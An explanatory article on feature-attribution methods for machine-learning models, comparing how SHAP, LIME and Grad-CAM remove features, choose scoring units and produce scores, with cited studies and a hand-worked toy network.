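In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, all measure the effect of removing features. They describe each method by how it removes features, which model output it explains, and how it turns the results into scores. These three choices are independent, and they combined them in new ways to create and compare more than 60 new methods.

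| Method | What replaces an absent unit | Output studied | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Effect of removing one unit |
| LIME, images | A default value, such as grey | Prediction | Coefficients of a linear model |
| LIME, tables | A random value from another bin | Prediction | Coefficients of a linear model |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other rows of the data | Prediction | Shapley values |
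| LossSHAP | Values consistent with the features present | Error of the prediction | Shapley values |

A score's meaning depends on the output being studied. A high SHAP score means the feature raised the prediction, while a high LossSHAP score means the feature made the prediction more accurate.

Covert and colleagues consider a feature fully removed only if its original value no longer affects the result. LIME for tables doesn't meet this standard, because it replaces a value with one from a different bin. If an applicant's debts are in the lowest quarter, for example, LIME can only replace them with higher debts. Blurring a photograph also fails, because a blurred patch keeps its broad colours. The LIME library's default for images fails too, because it fills each hidden superpixel with the mean colour of its original pixels.

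### A column and its exact copy

Suppose two columns of a table always contain the same value, and a model uses only the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both columns have a mean of 0 and equal 1 in the row being explained. The model returns 1 for this row and 0 on average, so SHAP divides a difference of 1 between the two columns.

The result depends on how the value function fills in the absent column. A conditional expectation averages the model's output over rows that match the features present:

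v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

A marginal expectation, also called an interventional expectation, keeps the present features fixed and takes the absent ones from the whole dataset, even if the combination could never occur:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

| Features present | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x₂ is present alone. The conditional expectation is then 1, because a row with x₂ = 1 must also have x₁ = 1. The marginal expectation doesn't account for this link, so it equals the mean of x₁, which is 0. Under conditional SHAP, whichever column joins first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets a score of 1/2. Under marginal SHAP, x₁ contributes 1 in both orders and x₂ contributes nothing, so the scores are 1 and 0.

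If two features are correlated but not identical, conditional SHAP shifts part of the credit from one to the other. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlation. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.5 and x₁ is independent, the conditional scores are 1, 2.25 and 2.75. As the correlation approaches 1, the scores of x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5.

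LIME for tables resembles marginal SHAP because it also ignores the link between present and absent columns. In the duplicated-column example, LIME's score for x₂ tends towards zero. LIME breaks more correlations than marginal SHAP because it draws every column separately. Marginal SHAP takes all the absent values from a single row, which preserves the correlations among them.

### The case for marginal expectations

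Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of the duplicated-column example to argue that conditional expectations are the wrong choice. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, and they distinguish the facts about a person from the numbers entered into the model. A bank clerk can type in a different income without changing the figure for debts, even if income and debts are correlated among real applicants. An analyst measuring the effect of setting one input should therefore leave the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, as a marginal expectation does. This requires no knowledge of how income and debts affect each other in the world.

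Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then approximated them with marginal expectations by assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues consider marginal expectations the correct choice for the definition itself. They wanted to discourage researchers from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

Sundararajan and Najmi found that conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to seven features that a linear model did not use. The model was trained on data from 442 diabetes patients and used only three of the ten features. In a fairness audit, such a score might lead someone to believe that a model uses a protected characteristic when it does not.

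Conditional expectations are also hard to estimate from limited data. Suppose no other row in the dataset shares any of a patient's exact values. Whichever feature is added first then identifies that patient's row, so it receives the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and the remaining features receive nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same score, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data has this effect. Counting nearby values as matches avoids the problem, but they found that the scores then depended on the definition of "nearby".

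Baseline Shapley, which uses a single reference, gives a score of zero to features the model doesn't use. Marginal SHAP averages Baseline Shapley scores over references drawn from the data. The analyst still has to choose those references, but the choice is explicit and doesn't require a model of how the features depend on each other.

### The case for conditional expectations

The main objection to marginal expectations is that they test the model on inputs that could not occur. In the duplicated-column example, they combine x₂ = 1 with other values of x₁, although the two columns never differ in the data. This is harmless there because the model ignores x₂, but a neural network may behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data.

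Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured the damage in a simulation where they knew the correct explanation. They generated 10,000 rows, and in 99% of them all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a common outlier detector, classified every row correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give the five highest scores to the first five features.

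Marginal SHAP failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Marginal SHAP combined values from different rows, which created new outliers, and the forest's outputs on those new rows distorted the scores. The scores may still describe how the forest responds to those rows, but they often misidentified what was unusual about the original outlier, which is what someone investigating a suspicious transaction wants to know.

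Frye and colleagues also point out that models with identical behaviour on real data can get different marginal scores. In the duplicated-column example, the models x₁, x₂ and 101x₁ − 100x₂ all return the same output whenever the columns match. Conditional SHAP gives each column 1/2 in all three models. The marginal scores are 1 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 1 for the second, and 101 and −100 for the third. These differences would matter if the columns stopped matching, for example because of a data-entry error, but otherwise they reflect only how someone wrote the formula.

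Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that assuming that features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extended KernelSHAP to handle dependent features and report that it approximates the true Shapley values more accurately. By "true" they mean the conditional values, so this result would not persuade Janzing and colleagues, who reject conditional expectations as the target.

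Covert and colleagues argue more generally that, of the ways to remove a feature, only the conditional expectation is consistent with the standard rules of probability. It is the output someone should expect from the model if they knew only some of the features. Janzing and colleagues consider what happens when someone changes the inputs, so the two sides partly disagree about what "absent" should mean.

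Frye and colleagues developed two ways to estimate conditional scores for large datasets. One trains a generative model to fill in absent features, and the other a model to predict the value function directly. Errors in either model affect the explanation. In the outlier experiment, they could use the exact distributions because they had generated the data.

### Choosing between them

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. Their example of the first case is a rejected loan applicant. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP scores. They then changed up to ten features to their average values, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more than following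 the conditional one.

This test favours marginal SHAP almost by construction. The model is linear before the final conversion to a probability, and in a linear model a feature's marginal score equals the drop in output when the feature is set to its average. The experiment still shows why conditional scores are a poor guide for that purpose, since they give some of the credit to features that have no effect on the model's output.

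Chen and colleagues used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to represent questions about the data. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to select a few genes from each correlated group and give the rest zero weight. Conditional SHAP spread credit across the groups and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP did. A biologist deciding which genes to test next would prefer the conditional ranking, because a gene may matter even if the lasso left it out.

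Changing the model can have a similar effect. When Chen and colleagues used elastic net regression, which spreads weight across correlated features, the marginal SHAP values reflected those correlations better.

Credit for unused features can be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional SHAP also assigned importance to body mass index, which the model did not use but is correlated with features it did. Sundararajan and Najmi regard such scores as a defect, but Chen and colleagues suggest using them to detect bias, because a model can depend indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out. They acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could also reveal such dependence.

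Researchers have not settled the question. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still describes it as controversial and compares the results of both versions on US census data.

The SHAP library generally uses marginal expectations by default, as Covert and colleagues noted in 2020. The main exception is its tree explainer, which takes absent values from background rows if the user supplies them and otherwise uses the training counts stored in the trees. Covert and colleagues describe the latter as a rough approximation to conditional expectations. But when Frye and colleagues tested TreeSHAP on a random forest that predicted LSD use, its scores were closer to marginal scores than to conditional ones. Anyone who publishes SHAP scores for correlated features should say which version they used.

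### When hiding a superpixel changes nothing

The LIME library hides a superpixel by replacing its pixels with their mean colour. If the superpixel already has a uniform colour, this leaves the image unchanged and so cannot change the network's output.

Suppose a network gives "beach" a probability of 0.9 when the sky is blue and 0.2 when it isn't. In one photograph, the cloudless sky is a single superpixel of uniform blue. By default, LIME hides a superpixel by filling it with its average color, which here is the same blue, so the probability stays at 0.9 and the sky scores zero. If LIME used black instead, the probability would fall to 0.2 and the sky would score 0.7 for the same network.

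This follows from a formula by Garreau and Mardaoui. At a very wide bandwidth, a superpixel's score tends towards

2 × (average output when the superpixel is visible − average output over all copies).

If a superpixel looks the same after LIME hides it, the model's average output is the same whether the superpixel is shown or hidden. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that an important superpixel can get a score near zero if its replacement looks similar to it. By default, LIME replaces a superpixel with its mean colour, which changes a uniform superpixel very little. Quickshift makes the problem more likely because it groups pixels with similar colours.

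Replacing superpixels with a fixed colour causes a narrower problem. LIME cannot measure the importance of a region that already has that colour, such as a black region replaced with black. A user can check for this by running LIME with two very different colours. If a superpixel scores near zero with one and high with the other, the first colour was probably too close to the original.

### Grey, blurred and generated fills

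A fill may also leave enough of an object for the network to recognize it. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the holes in four ways. They checked how often Inception-v3 still predicted the correct class and measured how similar each edited picture was to the original using MS-SSIM, an index that equals 1 for identical images.

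| Fill | Birds still classified correctly | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% | 1.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| Generated background | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| Random noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

Many image programs treat the grey fill as zero because they subtract the average colour of the training images before running the network. Agarwal and Nguyen did not test black. The generated backgrounds came from DeepFill-v1, an inpainting network trained to fill holes with plausible content.

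Blurring was the least effective way to remove the birds. The network still recognized more than a quarter of them, about three times as many as with generated backgrounds. With grey, it recognized about one and a half times as many as with generated backgrounds, possibly because the outline of the bird remained visible. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32.

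Random noise removed the birds most effectively but produced unrealistic pictures, which can also cause errors. In one photograph, the network gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.391. When LIME greyed out parts of the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. The strange grey shapes may have caused this drop, so a user who concludes that the background matters more than the car could be wrong.

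Agarwal and Nguyen examined 100,000 perturbed copies that LIME made from 200 photographs. The network assigned about 20% of them to three classes, jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). When a generative model filled in the removed regions, the predictions were spread almost evenly across the classes.

SHAP also produces unrealistic samples when it takes absent pixels from other images. In an example from Frye and colleagues, the result is a jumble of pixels from different handwritten digits. Because SHAP and LIME rely on unrealistic samples, their explanations of a model built to deceive them can be misleading.

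Filling removed regions with generated content improved LIME slightly in Agarwal and Nguyen's tests. LIME-G, their version with inpainting, reduced the error in locating objects from 28.05% to 26.55%. They also deleted pixels in order of importance and measured the average probability of the class as the image disappeared. A lower average means that the explanation ranked important pixels higher. With LIME-G, the average fell from 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet and from 0.192 to 0.158 on Places365, a dataset of scenes. LIME and LIME-G performed about equally on a third measure, whether the network recognizes the highlighted patch by itself.

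Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME-G's heat maps varied less between random seeds than LIME's, although LIME was more stable on photographs of birds and medium-sized objects. *Inpainting Insights* reports the opposite result, but it compared only the ten highest-ranked superpixels, while Agarwal and Nguyen compared whole heat maps, so the two findings may both be correct.

Inpainting also has practical limits. DeepFill-v1 can replace a missing bird with background, but when Agarwal and Nguyen used it to generate a background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. LIME hides about half of the superpixels at random, so the inpainting is often difficult. The inpainter took 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, which would add more than three minutes to an explanation that uses 1,000 copies of the image. These results are from 2019, and newer inpainting models may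 do better.

An inpainter fills the hidden region based on the visible pixels, so it works much like a conditional expectation. If LIME hides one wheel of a car, the inpainter may draw another wheel in its place. The prediction then barely changes, and the wheel gets a low score even if the network relies on wheels. A grey patch would give the wheel a higher score, but part of that score might come from the network's response to the grey.

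### Grad-CAM and zero activation

Grad-CAM doesn't remove features. Its gradients describe the effect of infinitesimal changes in the activations, so it needs no fill colour or background dataset and never runs the network on an altered image.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation implicitly compares the activation with zero. Suppose an activation is 3 and the gradient of the class score with respect to it is 0.2. The product, 0.6, estimates how much the class score would fall if the activation dropped to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. Grad-CAM makes a rougher version of this estimate because it uses the average gradient across each feature map.

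Saturation can make this estimate far too small. SHAP or LIME could detect the missing effect with a reference that switched the activation off.

Zero is also not a neutral value in every network. Suppose a network computes a class score of 2A from an activation A that is currently zero. Multiplying the slope by the activation gives 2 × 0 = 0. If an engineer instead stored B = A + 5 and computed the class score as 2B − 10, the network's output would be the same for every photograph, but the product would be 2 × 5 = 10. In a typical convolutional network, zero is a reasonable reference because it means that a filter's response did not exceed its threshold. The corresponding part of the photograph is not necessarily black or empty, however. A filter that responds to darkness, for example, may have zero activation over a brightly coloured patch.

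## The units that receive a score: columns, superpixels, pixels and feature-map cells

Every attribution depends on what counts as one unit. In a table, the analyst chooses the units, usually the existing columns. In a photograph, LIME scores superpixels drawn by a segmentation algorithm, and Grad-CAM scores cells in a grid fixed by the network's architecture. SHAP can score pixels, superpixels or a hierarchy of regions, depending on the estimator.

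The size of the units doesn't determine the sign or scale of their scores. A smooth Grad-CAM heat map contains only a few separate measurements, none of them negative. SHAP scores for a few large regions can be negative and add up to a known total.

### A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels

Many image networks take photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, making 150,528 numbers in total, and DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP score every one. LIME scores tens of superpixels. If the quickshift algorithm divides the photograph into 60 superpixels, they average 836 pixels each, about the area of a square 29 pixels wide. KernelSHAP can score the same superpixels.

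SHAP's partition explainer repeatedly halves the photograph. Eight rounds would produce 256 rectangles of 14 by 14 pixels, and single pixels would take about 16 rounds. In practice, the explainer reaches its evaluation limit long before that and shares the score of each undivided region equally among its pixels.

Dividing a rectangle's score equally among its pixels can distort the heat map. Suppose a 14 by 14 pixel rectangle scores 0.1 and a 56 by 56 pixel rectangle scores 0.4. Each pixel gets about 0.0005 in the small rectangle and 0.00013 in the large one, so the small rectangle looks four times as strong on the heat map, although its score is a quarter of the other's. LIME has the opposite tendency because it gives each superpixel one coefficient whatever its size, so a large superpixel may outrank a small one simply because it covers more of the object.

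Each Grad-CAM cell corresponds to a square of the input image. In VGG-16, the maps have 14 by 14 cells, and each square is 16 pixels wide. In ResNet-50, the final maps have 7 by 7 cells, and each square is 32 pixels wide.

### Upsampling and the receptive field

Software enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph, a step called upsampling. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which makes values change linearly between neighbouring cell centres. If one cell has a value of 1 and its neighbour a value of 0, a pixel halfway between their centres gets 0.5.

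The result looks smooth but contains no new detail. A single bright cell in a dark 7 by 7 map becomes a soft blob 64 pixels wide, more than a quarter of the photograph's width, even if the network responded to something much smaller. The blob's edge depends on where the cell centres lie, not on the object's outline. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their map can locate a cat but is too coarse to show why the network called it a "tiger cat".

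The area that can affect a cell, called its receptive field, is also much larger than the square beneath the cell. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers with three-by-three filters, in groups of two, two, three, three and three. A pooling step between groups halves the grid's height and width, so neighbouring cells are 1 pixel apart in the first group and 16 pixels apart in the last. Each convolution widens the receptive field by twice the current spacing, and each pooling step widens it by the spacing before pooling. The receptive field is therefore 5 pixels wide after the first group, then 14, 40, 92 and finally 196.

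A cell in the last layer of VGG-16 can respond to an area 196 pixels wide, about 150 times the area of the square that the heat map colours in. In ResNet-50, the receptive field is wider than the whole photograph. Pixels near the centre generally have more influence because more paths through the filters connect them to the cell, so the square is a reasonable first guess at what the cell responds to. But a bright cell over a dog's ear may depend partly on the dog's collar or the background. The link between cell and location is weaker still in vision transformers.

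### Columns as units

Table columns result from choices about how to record the data. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) changed one such choice while keeping the model fixed. The model used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They divided age into 12 equally wide intervals and replaced each age with the median of its interval. For one person, the size of age's SHAP score fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth most important.

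Age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. Hwang and colleagues warn that a lender could use this routine step to hide its model's reliance on age. The step also changes the input, because it replaces the person's age with the median of the interval. Part of the drop may therefore come from explaining a slightly different person, which a reader of the explanation could not notice.

Categorical features raise a similar problem because many models receive each one as several columns of ones and zeros (one-hot encoding). If smoking status becomes one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker", an explanation can give both columns a high score, although they contain the same fact. Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of such columns. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, instead suggest treating the columns as one unit from the start, which also stops SHAP from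 testing inputs that describe someone as both a smoker and a non-smoker.

### How segmentation changes the explanation

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared the effect of the units with the effect of the scoring formula. They explained the predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph either into a 7 by 7 grid or into about 49 superpixels with SLIC, an algorithm that clusters pixels by colour and position. To grade an explanation, they blanked out pixels in two separate runs, one starting from the lowest score and the other from the highest, and compared the network's average probability in each. The table gives the difference in percentage points, and higher is better.

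| Units | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Grid squares | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| SLIC superpixels | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| Grid squares, blended scores | 16.8 | 16.7 |
| SLIC superpixels, blended scores | 18.2 | 18.3 |

Without blending, replacing squares with superpixels raised the results by 2.4 and 2.9 points. LIME and SHAP never differed by more than 0.4 points. In all four rows, the fill fades towards the edge of each segment. The rows with blended scores differ from the others only in giving each pixel a weighted average of nearby segments' scores instead of its own segment's score. Part of the gain from blending may come from the test itself, because without blending all pixels in a segment have the same score and the test has to remove them in an arbitrary order.

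However, "LIME" and "SHAP" refer here only to two regression formulas applied to the same kinds of perturbed copies. The SHAP formula scales the data by the kernel but leaves the constant term unscaled, so its coefficients need not equal Shapley values. The choice of copies affected the results even more than the choice of segments. With thousands of copies, hiding segments at random gave 25.8 for LIME and 24.0 for SHAP, while copies with almost everything hidden or almost everything visible, similar to KernelSHAP's, gave 18.2 and 18.8. Standard LIME and KernelSHAP software use different copies, so their results may differ by more than the table suggests.

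Superpixels are less suitable for scanned documents, where the content lies in blocks of text. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* examines LIME explanations of a ResNet-50 trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. The explanations cover predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which the network often confuses. The paper compares superpixels with regular grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text.

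They measured how well the rankings from repeated runs agreed and how much of the network's behaviour the surrogate reproduced (R²). In the insertion test, they started from a masked page, restored the units from most to least important, and averaged the network's output. In the deletion test, they removed the units in the same order.

| Units | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
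|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and one background unit | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Agreement between runs depends heavily on the number of units, because a regression with fewer coefficients needs fewer perturbed copies to give stable estimates. The plain 4 by 4 grid, which ignores the text, was the most consistent, and text boxes combined with a fine grid were less consistent than SLIC.

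Text boxes did best on insertion and deletion, but adding the background as a single extra unit reduced the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179. The score may be higher without that unit because the background then stays visible throughout the test, which leaves the page more recognizable. If so, insertion scores are hard to compare across segmentations. The best surrogate reproduced only 57% of the variation in the network's output.

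The researchers also looked for a known flaw in the collection. Many pages carry an identification code that reveals their category, and networks learn to rely on it. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five units in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. The researchers attribute this to superpixels merging the small code with the surrounding page. But they chose the 15 documents because text boxes had found the code, so the comparison does not show how often SLIC finds a code that text boxes miss.

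Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, reported even larger differences for photographs of blood cells infected with malaria. They marked the parasite by hand in 85 images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, then measured its overlap with LIME's top superpixel. The average Jaccard index was 0.52 with default quickshift, 0.89 with tuned quickshift, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed. They had tuned all but the default to maximize this overlap, so the high values partly reflect the tuning. High overlap with the hand-marked area also doesn't establish what the network used to classify the image.

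People prefer some region shapes to others. Rashid and colleagues asked 20 participants to rank four explanations for each of four photographs. ShapBPT, whose regions follow colour boundaries, came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and SHAP's partition explainer in 6%. ShapBPT and the partition explainer use the same scoring formula but divide the photograph differently, so the gap between them mostly reflects which regions participants preferred.

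### Merging units changes their scores

*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) uses the sentence "raining cats and dogs" to show that different choices of units can produce conflicting scores. If one analyst scores "rain" and "-ing" separately and another scores "raining" as one word, the scores of the two pieces need not add up to the score of the word. There is no universally accepted way to divide the input.

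Suppose a network outputs 1 when patches A, B and C are all visible and 0 otherwise. The table gives the exact Shapley values and LIME's scores at a very wide bandwidth, with a reference that hides each patch completely.

| Units | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separately | 1/3 each | 1/4 each |
| A and B merged, C separate | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| All three merged | 1 | 1 |

Merging patches A and B lowers their total SHAP score from 2/3 to 1/2 and raises C's score from 1/3 to 1/2, although C has not changed. Under LIME, the merged patch's score equals the sum of A's and B's separate scores, but C's score doubles.

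Splitting a patch has the reverse effect. If an algorithm cuts A into ten pieces and the network needs all of them, each of the 12 units has a Shapley value of 1/12, and A's pieces together receive 10/12 of the credit. A region can therefore gain importance because its texture led the algorithm to cut it into more superpixels. LIME's scores would instead fall to near zero, at about 1/2¹¹, or 0.0005, for each of the 12 units by Garreau and Mardaoui's formula.

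For SHAP, the mismatch arises because the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the units involved. An interaction is an effect that appears only when several units are present together. Suppose one involves k of the units to be merged and m others. The k units receive k/(k + m) of it in total when scored separately, but 1/(m + 1) when merged into one unit. These shares differ only when the interaction involves at least two of the merged units and at least one other unit, as in the three-patch example.

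Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. In simulations with ten features, the difference between the group value and the sum for a linear model grew as the features became more correlated. The Shapley values were computed with conditional expectations, which make correlated features interact in the value function even if the model only adds them up.

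They also report a large gap for a non-linear model with independent features. Each interaction in that model involves only one feature from each of two groups, so the exact gap should be zero. The reported gap must come from something else, such as error in the estimated value function.

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) defines a different score for a group of variables, under which a conflict arises only from interactions that contain some but not all of the group's variables. In the three-patch example, the score for A and B together would be 2/3, the sum of their separate Shapley values.

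Merging is often worthwhile despite these differences. Putting 50 columns into five groups reduces the number of terms in the exact Shapley formula by a factor of more than 10¹³. Jullum and colleagues sorted 23 columns about car-insurance customers into three groups: personal information, driving record and car. For a customer who had once lost his licence, the explanation showed that his driving record had greatly increased the predicted probability of a claim, but the three scores could not show which entry in that record mattered.

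By default, LIME replaces a hidden superpixel with its mean colour, so merging two superpixels changes the colour that replaces them. For example, an image might have two uniform superpixels of ten pixels each, one with a brightness of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and a linear model might sum the pixels in the brighter one. Separately, both superpixels score zero because the fill matches their colour. If they are merged, the fill is 0.5 and the score is 10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 3. With a fixed reference colour, a merged superpixel's score for a linear model would equal the sum of the separate scores.

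### Sign and scale

SHAP scores have the same unit as the model's output. If the output is a probability, a region with a score of −0.05 contributes −5 percentage points to the difference between the output and the base value. Negative scores are especially useful when a feature's absence matters. Rashid and colleagues used Shapley values to explain a network that detects attributes such as brown hair and eyeglasses in photographs of faces. The values distinguished regions that supported an attribute from regions that counted against it, which standard Grad-CAM maps can't do.

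LIME's coefficients also have a sign and the unit of the output, but they don't necessarily add up to a difference between two of the model's outputs. In the three-patch example, they add up to 3/4, although hiding all three patches lowers the output by 1. The coefficients plus the regression's constant equal the surrogate's prediction for the original photograph. The constant is −1/4 in this example, so the surrogate predicts 0.5 where the network returns 1. A gap this large means the surrogate fits poorly at the input it is meant to explain.

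Grad-CAM's ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a value of zero may mean that a cell had no effect or that it counted strongly against the class. The usual rescaling of each map then turns values of 6, 8 and 10 into 0, 0.5 and 1, and does the same to values of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so a cell shown as zero may also have had a positive value. Red patches therefore can't be compared between photographs, or between maps of different classes for the same photograph.

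| Method | Unit | What fixes the unit | Sign | Scale | Output explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, images | Superpixel | Segmentation algorithm | Positive or negative | Unit of the output, no fixed total | Usually a probability |
| LIME, tables | Column, divided into bins | Analyst and binning rule | Positive or negative | Unit of the output, no fixed total | Probability or predicted quantity |
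| KernelSHAP | Column, word or superpixel | Analyst or segmentation algorithm | Positive or negative | Sums to output minus base value | Chosen by the user |
| TreeSHAP | Column | Analyst | Positive or negative | Sums to output minus base value | Chosen by the user |
| Partition explainer | Region, with its score shared among pixels | Halving rule and evaluation limit | Positive or negative | Sums to output minus base value | Chosen by the user |
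| DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP | Input number, such as one colour value of a pixel | Format of the model's input | Positive or negative | Sums to output minus base value, approximately for GradientSHAP | Chosen by the user |
| Grad-CAM | Feature-map cell | Architecture and chosen layer | Zero or positive | Usually 0 to 1 within each map | Usually a class score |

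## One small network explained by all three methods

On a real photograph, SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM may disagree because they score different units, use different references or explain different outputs. We can remove those differences in a network small enough to work out by hand, so any remaining disagreement comes from the scoring rules.

Suppose a network looks at an image made of four patches. It has a single feature map, A, with four cells, and each patch controls one cell. Hiding a patch sets its cell to 0, which is also the value that Grad-CAM implicitly compares an activation with. All three methods then score the same four units against the same reference, and they explain the same output, y. The network comes in three versions with different last layers:

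- The all-three network has A = (1, 1, 1, 0) and computes y = ReLU(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ − 2). Its output is 1, and it drops to 0 if any of the first three patches is missing.
- The any-one network has the same A and computes y = min(1, A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄). Its output stays at 1 as long as at least one of the first three patches is visible.
- The linear network has A = (1, 1, 0, 0) and computes y = 3A₁ − A₂, which is 2. Patch 1 raises the output and patch 2 lowers it.

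### The scores

The all-three network is the earlier three-patch example with a fourth patch that has no effect, so each useful patch again gets 1/3 from SHAP and 1/4 from LIME at a very wide bandwidth. In the any-one network, patch 1 raises the output by 1 only if it is added before patches 2 and 3. That happens in a third of all orders, so its SHAP score is also 1/3.

Wide-bandwidth LIME averages patch 1's contribution equally over the eight coalitions of the other three patches. Two of the eight contain neither patch 2 nor patch 3, so patch 1 scores 2/8 = 1/4, the same as in the all-three network.

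For Grad-CAM, the activations in the all-three network add up to 3, above the threshold of 2, so the slope is 1 in all four cells. The average slope is therefore 1, and the map is (1, 1, 1, 0). In the any-one network, the total of 3 is above the ceiling of 1, so a small change in any cell has no effect on the output. Every slope is zero, and the map is blank.

In the linear network, SHAP and LIME both return (3, −1, 0, 0). Grad-CAM averages the slopes 3, −1, 0 and 0 to get 0.5, then multiplies the feature map by this average to get (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). It gives patches 1 and 2 the same score, although patch 2 lowers the output. The "counterfactual" version of Grad-CAM, meant to show evidence against a class, also misses patch 2's negative effect, because it flips the average slope to −0.5 and ReLU then sets the whole map to zero. HiResCAM, which skips the averaging, gives the correct 3 and −1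 before ReLU.

| Method | All-three network | Any-one network | Linear network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 3, −1, 0, 0 |
| LIME, very wide bandwidth | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 3, −1, 0, 0 |
| LIME, default bandwidth | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.02 | 0.06, 0.06, 0.06, −0.01 | 3, −1, 0, 0 |
| LIME, very narrow bandwidth | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, −1, 0, 0 |
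| Grad-CAM | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |

The LIME rows assume many copies and no penalty on the coefficients.

On the all-three network, SHAP, wide-bandwidth LIME and Grad-CAM each highlight the same three patches equally, so their heat maps look the same after rescaling. But the SHAP scores add up to the network's output of 1, while Grad-CAM's cell values add up to 3. Grad-CAM's values are Shapley values only for Cai's linear approximation of the network, which predicts an output of 1 − 3 = −2 with everything hidden. The real output is 0, because ReLU never outputs a negative number.

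### Why SHAP gives opposite networks the same scores

Covering one patch would ruin the all-three network's prediction but leave the any-one network's prediction unchanged. Yet SHAP gives the patches the same scores in both networks, and so does LIME at a wide bandwidth.

Patch 1 matters in the all-three network when patches 2 and 3 are both present, and in the any-one network when both are absent. SHAP gives these two situations the same weight, because a patch is as likely to be added first as last, so it can't distinguish the two networks. The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, can't distinguish them either.

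LIME's surrogate differs between the two networks in its constant term. At a wide bandwidth, the constant is −1/4 for the all-three network and +1/2 for the any-one network. A display of highlighted superpixels doesn't show the constant. R² doesn't distinguish the networks either, because it is 3/7, or about 0.43, for both.

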